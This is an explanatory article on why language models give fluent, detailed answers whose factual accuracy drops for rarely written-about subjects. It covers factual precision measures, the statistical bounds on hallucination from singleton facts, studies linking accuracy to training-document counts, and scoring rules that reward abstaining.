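# Whether fluent, detailed answers from language models are accurate, and how uneven training text affects specialist topics

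## What fluency, detail, text coverage and calibration mean

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and many people now ask them questions about medicine, law or history that they once would have looked up with a search engine or in a reference book. The answers are clean and confident on nearly any subject, but their accuracy varies much more than their prose does. This seems to be partly because the model learned from more writing about some subjects than others.

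Suppose a user asks a chatbot "What is asthma, and how is it treated?" and then asks the same about ribose-5-phosphate isomerase deficiency, an inherited metabolic disorder that most doctors will never see. The example is hypothetical, but *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* put a question of this form to ten chatbots about MOGAD, a rare neurological condition. Suppose both answers are a dozen sentences long and cover the definition, cause, symptoms, diagnosis and treatment. Nearly every statement in the asthma answer is right, but the other answer may name the wrong gene or give the treatment for a different disorder. A reader who knows neither disease can't tell from the text which answer is more accurate.

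Outside medicine, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*. They asked GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and two much smaller models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They ranked these subjects by Wikipedia page views. The "head" is the small group that draws the first third of all views, and the "tail" is the very large group that shares the last third. Software then split each answer into single claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. The results for GPT-5's English answers are below, with the head first and the tail second.

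| Subject | Sentences per answer | Claims per answer | Claims that the subject's own page supports | The same, with Wikipedia search results added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 11.8 → 9.6 | 30.0 → 27.2 | 74% → 50% | 66% → 53% |
| Disasters | 12.8 → 11.0 | 25.2 → 25.1 | 88% → 63% | 76% → 62% |
| Cars | 11.8 → 11.8 | 27.0 → 26.7 | 77% → 63% | 67% → 59% |

Cars give the clearest comparison. Answers about obscure cars were as long as those about famous ones and made practically the same number of claims, but the share of claims with support was 14 points lower. Some unsupported claims may still be true, because obscure subjects have short Wikipedia pages that leave out many facts. If that explained the whole gap, extra evidence should have raised the scores for obscure subjects, but it hardly raised GPT-5's. However, the extra evidence also lowered the scores for famous subjects by 8 to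 12 points, so the checking software, itself a small language model, probably makes more mistakes when it has more text to process. The finding that answers about obscure subjects have less support looks solid, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

### How a model produces an answer

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. After "so long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks a word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick less probable words. The program answers questions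 in the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it is likely to pick "Charles" and then "Darwin".

A model completing the sentence "This disorder is caused by mutations in the gene" has to supply a name. The wording up to that point is nearly the same for any inherited disease. If the model was trained on plenty of text about the disease, it puts most of the probability on one name. If it was trained on little, the probability may spread over a dozen plausible names or concentrate on a wrong one. The program picks a name in either case and the sentence is equally grammatical, so the reader can't see how the probability was spread.

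These probabilities come from training text. Companies with closed models do not publish the details, but open models learn mainly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's snapshots of the web, with Wikipedia and books added. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. In this first stage, called pretraining, the program predicts each next token, compares its prediction with the actual token and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual one more likely next time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in this procedure marks statements as true or false. The program therefore learns from a false sentence in good English the same way it learns from a true one.

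After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity. Developers address this with post-training. They train the model further on instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses where raters preferred one, then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

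The preference pairs matter most for fluency. Jurafsky and Martin reprint one that asks what malaria is. The preferred response quotes a definition from a US public health agency, and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." That preference is sensible for malaria, but nothing in the pair indicates that malaria is widely written about, so many such pairs could plausibly push a model towards confidently defining any disease. In another pair, the preferred response, about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, is false.

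It is less clear how much post-training changes what a model has learned. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared the internals of models before and after post-training. It found that the models still stored facts in the same locations, though post-training adapted the stored representations and added some new ones. The internal pattern linked to refusing a question changed. This fits the view that post-training affects how a model responds, including when it declines to answer, more than the facts it has stored.

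### Why form takes less text than fact

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared RoBERTa models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words of text. One test paired an acceptable English sentence with an unacceptable one that differed by a single edit, and measured how often the model gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. With 100 million words, the score was within 9 points of the human score, and increasing the text to about 30 billion words added only 6 more. Scores on a test that needs commonsense knowledge to work out which words refer to the same thing barely changed until somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Scores on broader language-understanding tasks rose fastest beyond 1 billion words, and most showed no sign of levelling off at 30 billion.

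The models learned grammatical agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words of training text. Constructions with "who" and "what" took up to 100 million words. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because related words in these constructions can be far apart, and partly because the constructions are comparatively rare, whereas a large share of sentences contain several instances of agreement.

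These were small models by current standards, and commonsense is different from the facts about one named disease. The figure of 100 million words also makes them look somewhat better than they are. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), GPT-2 models trained on up to 100 million words hardly beat chance on tests of question formation. Most of that objection doesn't apply to commercial models trained on trillions of tokens. Later work also supports the order of learning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that general grammar scores level off well before models learn the meaning of constructions such as "let alone".

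OpenAI attributes the difference to the kind of pattern involved. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent rules, so errors there disappear as models grow. A pet's birthday is arbitrary and can't be inferred from other pets' birthdays, so a model can produce it reliably only if the training text contained it.

Disease descriptions combine both kinds of pattern. Thousands of encyclopedia entries, hospital leaflets and review articles cover cause, symptoms, diagnosis and treatment in roughly that order. People's questions are just as uniform. *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions* collected the most frequent Google questions about ten uncommon retinal conditions. For all ten, the first question was "What is" followed by the condition's name, and for at least eight, the second or third asked whether the disease can be cured, corrected or reversed. A model can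 learn this template from text about diseases in general and apply it to a disease that rarely appears in its training text. But the details specific to that disease, such as the gene, enzyme or drug involved, may appear in only a handful of documents.

When a language model lacks the right detail, it often seems to substitute something better known. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that, across several question sets, roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. If medicine follows the same pattern, a model asked about a rare metabolic disorder would tend to give the gene or treatment for a better-known related disorder. Errors can also be cruder. When OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a researcher's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

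The template account is still partly inference. Braslavski and colleagues found that answers about obscure rivers and disasters used a narrower vocabulary than answers about famous ones. Stock phrasing would produce this, but minor rivers may also just resemble each other. The effect nearly vanished for cars. *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, on a rare and poorly characterised condition in men, reports that readability was stable while accuracy varied with the topic of the question. This also fits the template account, but the study covers one condition and has no common disease for comparison.

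### The terms, and how they differ

**Fluency** is how grammatical, idiomatic and well organised a text is, whether or not it is true. For example, "Insulin cures asthma" is fluent but false. Translators have long scored translations separately for how faithful they are to the original and how well they read.

**Detail** is the number of specific, checkable claims in an answer. Advice to see a specialist who knows the patient's history makes an answer longer without adding detail. A sentence that names a gene, a chromosome and the year of the first report adds at least three claims.

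**Factual precision** is the share of those claims that are true. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned the idea into a standard measurement. They split an answer into atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each, and check each against a reference source that users consider reliable:

factual precision = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

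An answer with 30 claims, 24 of which the source supports, scores 80%. A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answers, excluding those it declines. The test scores individual claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. The test asked for biographies, and the version of ChatGPT used at the time averaged 58%, falling from 80% for the most written-about people to 16% for the least written-about.

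The measure assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim counts equally. The last assumption suits medicine poorly, because a wrong dose would lower an answer's score no more than a wrong date of discovery. Precision also does not measure completeness, so an answer that makes only one claim scores 100% if that claim is true.

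A **hallucination** is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Stating a wrong gene name without a caveat is a hallucination, for example, while giving the same name with "possibly, though I could not confirm this" is a milder error.

**Text coverage** is how much training text states the facts about a subject, and the **long tail** is the many subjects that each appear in little text. Outsiders can seldom search a commercial model's training text, so researchers use stand-ins such as Wikipedia page views, which *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) calls a reasonable but imperfect proxy. Coverage also varies between facts about the same subject. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models are generally better at naming an institution than at giving its founding date, and that how often a fact appears depends far more on how people write about that type of fact than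 on how prominent the subject is. For example, every document about a disease may mention its main symptom, while only two give the usual age of onset.

**Prevalence** is the share of a population that has a disease. The US National Institutes of Health count a disease as rare when it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, as *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* notes. More prevalent diseases often have more text coverage, but cystic fibrosis is rare by that definition and has been written about extensively in journals and patient leaflets for decades.

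**Confidence** is the probability of being right that is attached to an answer. The model may state it in words, or a researcher may compute it from the model's outputs. **Calibration** is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be right. A model can be well calibrated even if it can't answer many questions. OpenAI gives the example of a model that can't understand Māori and states this in response to a question in that language. Calibration also doesn't guarantee **discrimination**, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

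### Three separate questions

The river and car results suggest that the amount of text about a subject predicts accuracy, but results from a newer model are mixed. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured a subject's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a public database. From the least to the most popular subjects, GPT-5.4's factual precision fell from 69% to 62%, while its completeness rose from 34% to 47%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both, and Llama 4 Scout barely changed on either. So whether more text predicts accuracy may depend on the model, and on whether "accurate" means making few false claims or supplying many of the true ones.

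GPT-5 wrote nearly as much about obscure subjects as about famous ones, so the length of an answer was a poor guide to how well known its subject was. Length could still help predict accuracy if, among several answers to the same question, the longer ones tended to be either more accurate or less accurate.

The wording of an answer doesn't show how the model's probabilities were spread, but a stated confidence figure could. Suppose a chatbot attached 95% to its claim about the cause of asthma and 40% to the gene it named for the isomerase disorder. If its past claims at those levels had been right about 95% and 40% of the time, the reader would know to look up the gene.

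## The statistical argument that rarely written facts produce errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023) analyzed the difficulty with arbitrary facts, such as pets' birthdays, mathematically. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, they proved that a model that closely imitates its training text must generate some false statements. For certain kinds of fact, the rate of false statements depends on how many of those facts appear only once in the text.

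The proof covers only arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday. Somebody who had read a million such posts still couldn't work out this one. But 572 < 120523 follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a model that has learned the rules can get it right without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala call facts like this systematic and see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

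The argument is set up to favour the model as much as possible. The training text is a random sample of documents from a source that never changes. Each document contains at most one fact, and no document contains a falsehood. Nobody asks the model questions, so misleading questions can't cause errors. These assumptions rule out the usual explanations for errors, such as false or outdated training text, so any remaining errors must have another cause.

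### Estimating how many facts the text left out

Some true statements never reached the training text, and the argument depends on how common these are. This can be estimated from the text alone, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them belong to species that she caught only once. The Good-Turing estimate is that her next butterfly has a 50 in 1,000, or 5%, chance of belonging to a species she hasn't caught yet.

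The reason is that two sums are nearly equal. Suppose one species makes up a share q of all butterflies. The chance that n catches miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the species adds q(1 − q)ⁿ to the expected share of butterflies from uncaught species. The chance of catching it exactly once is nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds 1/n of that, or q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, to the expected share of catches that are the only one of their species. These two contributions differ by a factor of 1 − q, which is close to 1 for any rare species. Summed over all species, the two expected shares differ by at most 1/n.

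The same reasoning applies to training text, with facts in place of species. If 20% of the training documents state a fact that no other training document states, then about 20% of new documents from the same source would state a fact that is absent from the training text.

### The bound

A model that imitates the source well has to reproduce this feature. If 20% of new documents would contain unseen facts, the model should put roughly 20% of its probability on statements it hasn't seen. But because the facts are arbitrary, the model has no basis for separating the true unseen statements from the false ones. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, since Alexa Wilkins ate only one of thousands of possible lunches last Tuesday. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements.

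Kalai and Vempala state the result as follows. For any training method, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g(H) | The share of the model's generated statements that are false. g is the model's probability for each statement, and H is the set of false statements |
| MF | The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by n (the "monofact" rate) |
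| Mis(g, p) | Miscalibration, from 0 to 1: how far the model's probabilities g are from the frequencies p in the source, after averaging p over statements to which the model gives similar probability |
| s | Sparsity: there are at most e⁻ˢ true statements for every false one |
| δ | The chance, chosen in advance, that the bound fails |
| n | The number of training documents |

The last two terms are small when n is large and false statements are plentiful. With a million false statements for each true one, 100 million documents and δ = 0.01, they total less than 0.001. If we ignore them, the model's rate of false statements is at least the monofact rate minus its miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches are the only record of the lunch they describe. A well-calibrated model that generated such posts would then invent about half of them.

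The bound also assumes regularity, meaning that after training, no unseen statement is more likely than any other to be true, or more common on average in the source. Kalai and Vempala relax this assumption somewhat, which weakens the bound.

The theorem uses an unusual definition of calibration, under which statements that the model generates with a given probability must have, on average, the same probability in the source. This definition doesn't depend on whether the statements are true, so a model that gives every possible statement the same probability is perfectly calibrated even though nearly everything it generates is false. The theorem therefore has no direct bearing on whether a chatbot's stated confidence is trustworthy.

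### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

Kalai and Vempala extended the argument with two colleagues in OpenAI's 2025 paper, which adds questions and the option of answering "I don't know". It compares generating an answer with an easier task, deciding whether a given answer is valid. The classification test is a mixture in which half the answers are valid ones from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels an answer valid if it gives that answer a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. OpenAI proved that

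error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − miscalibration

where V is the number of valid answers. When different questions have different numbers of answers, V is the largest number of valid answers to any question and E is the smallest number of errors.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the test. A false answer that the model labels valid makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, at least twice as much. A true answer that the model labels an error is more common in the source than in the model's output, and a calibrated model has to place the difference in probability on other low-probability answers, nearly all of which are false.

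Miscalibration is also simpler in this version. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all answers above the 1/E threshold and the total that the source gives them. OpenAI argues that this gap should be small after pretraining. If the model gave those answers too much probability overall, scaling them all down by the same factor would improve its predictions. Training makes changes that improve predictions, so it should remove a gap that such a simple change could fix.

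An unseen arbitrary fact turns the classification test into a coin flip. A model that never saw Maria's birthday can't do better than 50% at sorting her real birthday from random wrong ones. Twice 50% is 100%, so the error rate when generating is about the full share of questions with unseen answers. The Good-Turing estimate then gives the size of that share. OpenAI calls its version the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With probability at least 99%,

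error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

### An example with birthdays

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so 2/E is about 0.005. The sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, is about 0.015. Both terms are subtracted from the singleton rate, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI also describes a calibrated method that memorises every birthday it sees and guesses the rest at random. The paper's formula limits that method's error rate to 20.1%, so the 18% bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

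The singleton rate is a share of statements, and the share of people can be quite different. Suppose a text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them give the birthday of a person whose birthday appears only once. If the other 80 million repeat the birthdays of 10 million well-known people eight times each, two-thirds of the people in the text have a singleton birthday, but the singleton rate is still 20%.

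The errors need not fall on the singletons either. The memorising method gets all of them right, and its errors are about people whose birthdays were missing from the training text. The number of singletons matters because it indicates how much is missing, just as the number of species caught only once indicates how many the naturalist hasn't found.

The 18% figure also depends on people asking about each birthday as often as the source mentions it. Someone with a rare disease may ask dozens of questions about a subject the source hardly mentions, so their share of wrong answers could be much higher.

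The formula is less informative for small classes of fact. With 1 million birthday statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8%. With 100,000, the sampling term is 0.33 and the bound drops below zero, so the proof no longer guarantees any errors, though the model may make just as many.

### Why a model that declines escapes the bound

Neither proof makes hallucination inevitable, despite the title of the 2023 paper. OpenAI describes a simple program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it declines far more often than people do in ordinary text, so it imitates that text badly. In the birthday example, a model with no errors would have a miscalibration of at least 0.18.

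OpenAI therefore calls errors inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. Post-training can make a model less likely to imitate text and more likely to decline to answer. Kalai and Vempala had already suggested that this shift explains why post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration.

Poor calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, trace unavoidable hallucination to a simpler property they call innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. If all the training text is true, a model that only repeats it can't hallucinate. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about sparse and regular facts, a model that produces new statements will almost certainly produce some false ones, whatever its calibration. Das and Srivastava also show that more training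 text alone can't remove these errors while the model keeps producing new statements.

Declining to answer therefore works where other departures from calibration may not, because the model makes no new factual statement. But innovation, meaning the production of statements absent from the training text, is harmful only where those statements are all equally doubtful. For example, a model also innovates when it writes a new and correct sum.

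### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Training models to decline more often could prevent these errors, but OpenAI argues that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions about rare diseases, two models can each answer 60 correctly. The first declines the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and gets 4 of the 40 right, so it scores 64 and ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers.

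OpenAI looked at ten widely used tests, nine of which graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The peer-reviewed version (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, in *Nature*) makes this point in its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The arithmetic shows that such grading rewards guessing, but it is harder to tell how much of the guessing in current chatbots comes from this incentive, because the 2025 paper doesn't compare the same model trained under two grading rules.

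The proposed remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p > t. Suppose a model has a leading candidate for the gene behind a rare disorder. The table shows the model's expected score for naming that gene, and the model should decline to answer wherever the score is negative.

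| Chance that the gene is right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. The correct figure is 3, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses in its tests of open models.

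The rule works only if the model has a reasonable estimate of p and acts on it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that scoring under an equivalent rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model's estimate is right.

Models also have trouble acting on their confidence estimates. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty in the instructions and found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error far exceeded the reward for a right answer. Their stated confidence stayed flat, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right, but they failed to adjust their decisions about when to answer.

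*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that when the instructions set no confidence threshold for answering, Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, became more likely to decline than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When the instructions did set a threshold, the model took it into account but gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

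So stating the penalty in a prompt probably won't be enough, and developers may have to train models to follow it, which has also been difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train one model on randomly chosen targets. The attempt failed, and its developers blamed the noise that the changing targets added to training.

### Which medical facts are arbitrary

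Neither proof is about medicine, and medical facts aren't all clearly either arbitrary or systematic. The year in which a doctor first described a disease is arbitrary, as is the number of families known to have it. Many other facts can be partly inferred from general knowledge. Most inherited enzyme deficiencies are recessive, for example, so a model that has never read about a particular one can usually guess its inheritance pattern correctly.

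Some gene names are easier to guess than others. The gene behind ribose-5-phosphate isomerase deficiency is called RPIA, an abbreviation of the enzyme's name, so the disease's name is a strong hint. Alexander disease, a rare brain disorder, is named after a doctor, so its name doesn't help identify the gene, GFAP. But a model that has learned which genes are active in the brain can still rule out many candidates. When such hints exist, the regularity assumption fails, and a model could do better than the bound implies.

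How often text repeats a fact matters just as much. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a book or research article usually appears in many places, such as catalogues, indexes and its author's web pages. Few titles therefore appear only once in the training text, and the theorem doesn't imply that a model must invent them. Yet models were notorious for inventing titles. The paper also mentions lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting made-up court cases, and well-known cases presumably appear in many documents too. Kalai and Vempala think such inventions may have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store many facts.

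The same probably holds for the central facts about many rare diseases. Databases, review articles and later case reports tend to name the gene responsible once researchers have identified it. If a model gets such a gene wrong, the singleton argument probably isn't the main explanation. The argument applies better to details that may appear in only one case report, such as the dose that helped a particular patient or the age at which an unusual symptom began. Kalai and Vempala's bound can apply separately to each type of fact, so in principle researchers could estimate one rate for genes and another for doses. They would still need to measure how accuracy changes with the number of relevant documents.

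### Experiments with facts that appear once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the argument by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with very simple models that learned facts about films, where each fact consisted of an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. A rate as low as 50% is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

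Some of these errors probably had a different cause. The models chose each item based only on the one before it, so they could easily combine one film's director with another film's genre. Versions that used more of the preceding items produced fewer false statements, although Miao and Kearns report the same overall relationship.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates were again associated with fewer false statements. In one T5 model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked to complete specific facts hardly changed, so it doesn't seem to have learned much more. Miao and Kearns think it instead generated well-learned facts more often.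 That helps when the prompt leaves the subject open, but it is less clear that it would help someone who asks about a particular disease.

The effect also depended on the type of model. In both GPT-2 models, repetition near the end of training increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8% to 10%. The strength of the relationship varied widely between models and datasets, so Miao and Kearns did not treat the bound as an exact formula. Their results support the direction of the relationship it predicts, but they come from artificial conditions and models far smaller than current chatbots.

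### What the bounds leave open about length

Neither bound contains a term for the length of an answer. For open-ended requests such as a biography, OpenAI suggests counting the whole answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, while acknowledging that degrees of error would be more natural. Under that rule, longer answers fail more often because they contain more claims. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one with 30 claims has a 79% chance, though expected factual precision is 95% in both cases. Experiments are needed to find out whether the thirtieth claim is more or less reliable than the tenth, because the theory gives no reason to expect either.

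## Accuracy compared with the amount of training text

The singleton argument concerns facts that appear once or not at all in the training text. It doesn't predict how much a model improves when a fact appears in ten or ten thousand documents. To measure this effect, researchers need searchable training text and a way to find the documents relevant to a question. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured it on a large scale, mostly with models whose developers had released the training text.

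### Counting relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues counted a training document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with an entity linker, a program that matches each name in a text to one entry in a database, because a search for the word "Dante" would miss passages that call him Alighieri and would pick up other people with the same name. If a question named several things, they used the one that shared the most documents with the answer. The linker took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text on 128 processor cores.

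The counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without stating where he was born. When Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some of it, and 40% were not useful. They dropped every question with a count of zero, because a zero might only mean that the linker had failed, so the results leave out subjects that the text never covers. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a stricter count, which requires both names to appear in the same sentence. This probably excludes many irrelevant documents, but it misses facts that a text spreads over two sentences.

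Kandpal and colleagues then tested two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On average, each tenfold increase in documents added about 10 points. Accuracy rose in a similar way for the other models and on Natural Questions. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

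Counting only the documents that mention the subject, or only those that mention the answer, predicted accuracy less well. Accuracy rose with both counts overall, but among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. A model may therefore get an obscure fact wrong even when the subject is famous.

### Whether obscure questions are just harder

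These results are correlations, and people may ask easier questions about popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with the human raters who had answered Natural Questions. The raters did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. However, the raters had the relevant Wikipedia text, so this tested their reading, not their memory. Wikipedia pages on obscure subjects are also shorter, which makes an answer easier to find.

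In a more convincing check, Kandpal and colleagues gave the same models the paragraph containing the answer in the prompt, and GPT-Neo's accuracy also fell as the number of relevant documents rose. The models could evidently interpret questions about obscure subjects but had not learned the facts needed to answer them. This still doesn't prove that the number of documents is the cause, since obscure facts could be harder to learn for some other reason, such as unusual names.

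### Removing and adding documents

To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. They grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and sampled 100 from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to any sampled question and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but only slightly worse on questions that had few, because the original model could rarely answer those anyway.

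The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the new model had less training and was slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose relevant documents they had deleted. Comparing these with similar questions whose documents stayed in would have more clearly separated the effect of losing relevant documents from the general decline. The experiment also deleted all the relevant documents at once, so it can't show how much a model gains when their number rises from ten to a hundred.

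*Rewriting History* (2025) also tested the effect of adding relevant documents to the training text and removing them. Additions consistently raised accuracy and removals lowered it, but models still failed to learn some facts after the additions and learned others despite the removals. The searches for relevant documents may have missed some, or the models may have inferred the answers from related text.

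Invented facts avoid that difficulty because no other document contains them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted four fictional texts into the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. Models tend to forget a fact when it stops appearing, so a control program adjusted the insertions during training. In total, the insertions replaced 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the training data. That is about 6.5 million tokens per text, equivalent to 6,500 copies of a 1,000-token text. The aim was for the model to learn the texts robustly, so this amount isn't a minimum, and larger models may well need far less.

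None of these experiments establishes how many documents a model needs to learn a given fact. In a document count, a review article that explains a disease counts the same as an index that lists its name, and a thousand copies of one page count the same as a thousand separate articles. Two subjects with equal counts can therefore have very different amounts of information in the training text.

### Page views as a substitute

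Wikipedia page views are much easier to collect than document counts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, and used each subject's monthly views to estimate how often people discuss it on the web. The questions cover 16 types of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. GPT-3 did best of the ten models tested, answering 35% of the questions correctly.

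Accuracy rose with page views for almost every type of fact. The correlation (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was roughly 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The small model probably knew so little about any subject that popularity made little difference to its accuracy.

Questions about which country something is in were an exception, with high accuracy regardless of the subject's popularity. A model can often guess the country from the name, just as it can guess that a rare enzyme deficiency is recessive. When asked about colours, models often answered "red", which is sometimes right. So a right answer about an obscure subject doesn't always mean that the model learned the fact, and a test made up of guessable facts will understate how much text coverage affects accuracy.

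### What larger models gain

Kandpal and colleagues also asked whether larger models would solve the problem. For questions in the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match the accuracy of the human raters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. They give 10¹⁵ as an example elsewhere in the paper, and their estimates vary by model and question set.

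The estimate is more useful as an illustration of slow progress than as a forecast. It extends a line fitted to models that differ in size by a factor of about 300 to models millions of times larger. The target is also demanding, because the raters could read the relevant text while the models had to rely on memory.

Results on PopQA are similar. On its 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3 got 19%. *When Not to Trust Language Models* concludes that size mainly helps with popular facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues call it highly beneficial for rare ones. Their results differ less than their conclusions, since both studies found that accuracy on rare facts rose slowly as models grew.

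Kandpal and colleagues expected little improvement from more training text either. If a collection grows fivefold and the number of documents mentioning each fact grows in proportion, a fact that appeared in 10 documents appears in 50. On the largest BLOOM model's curve, that increase adds roughly 7 points of accuracy.

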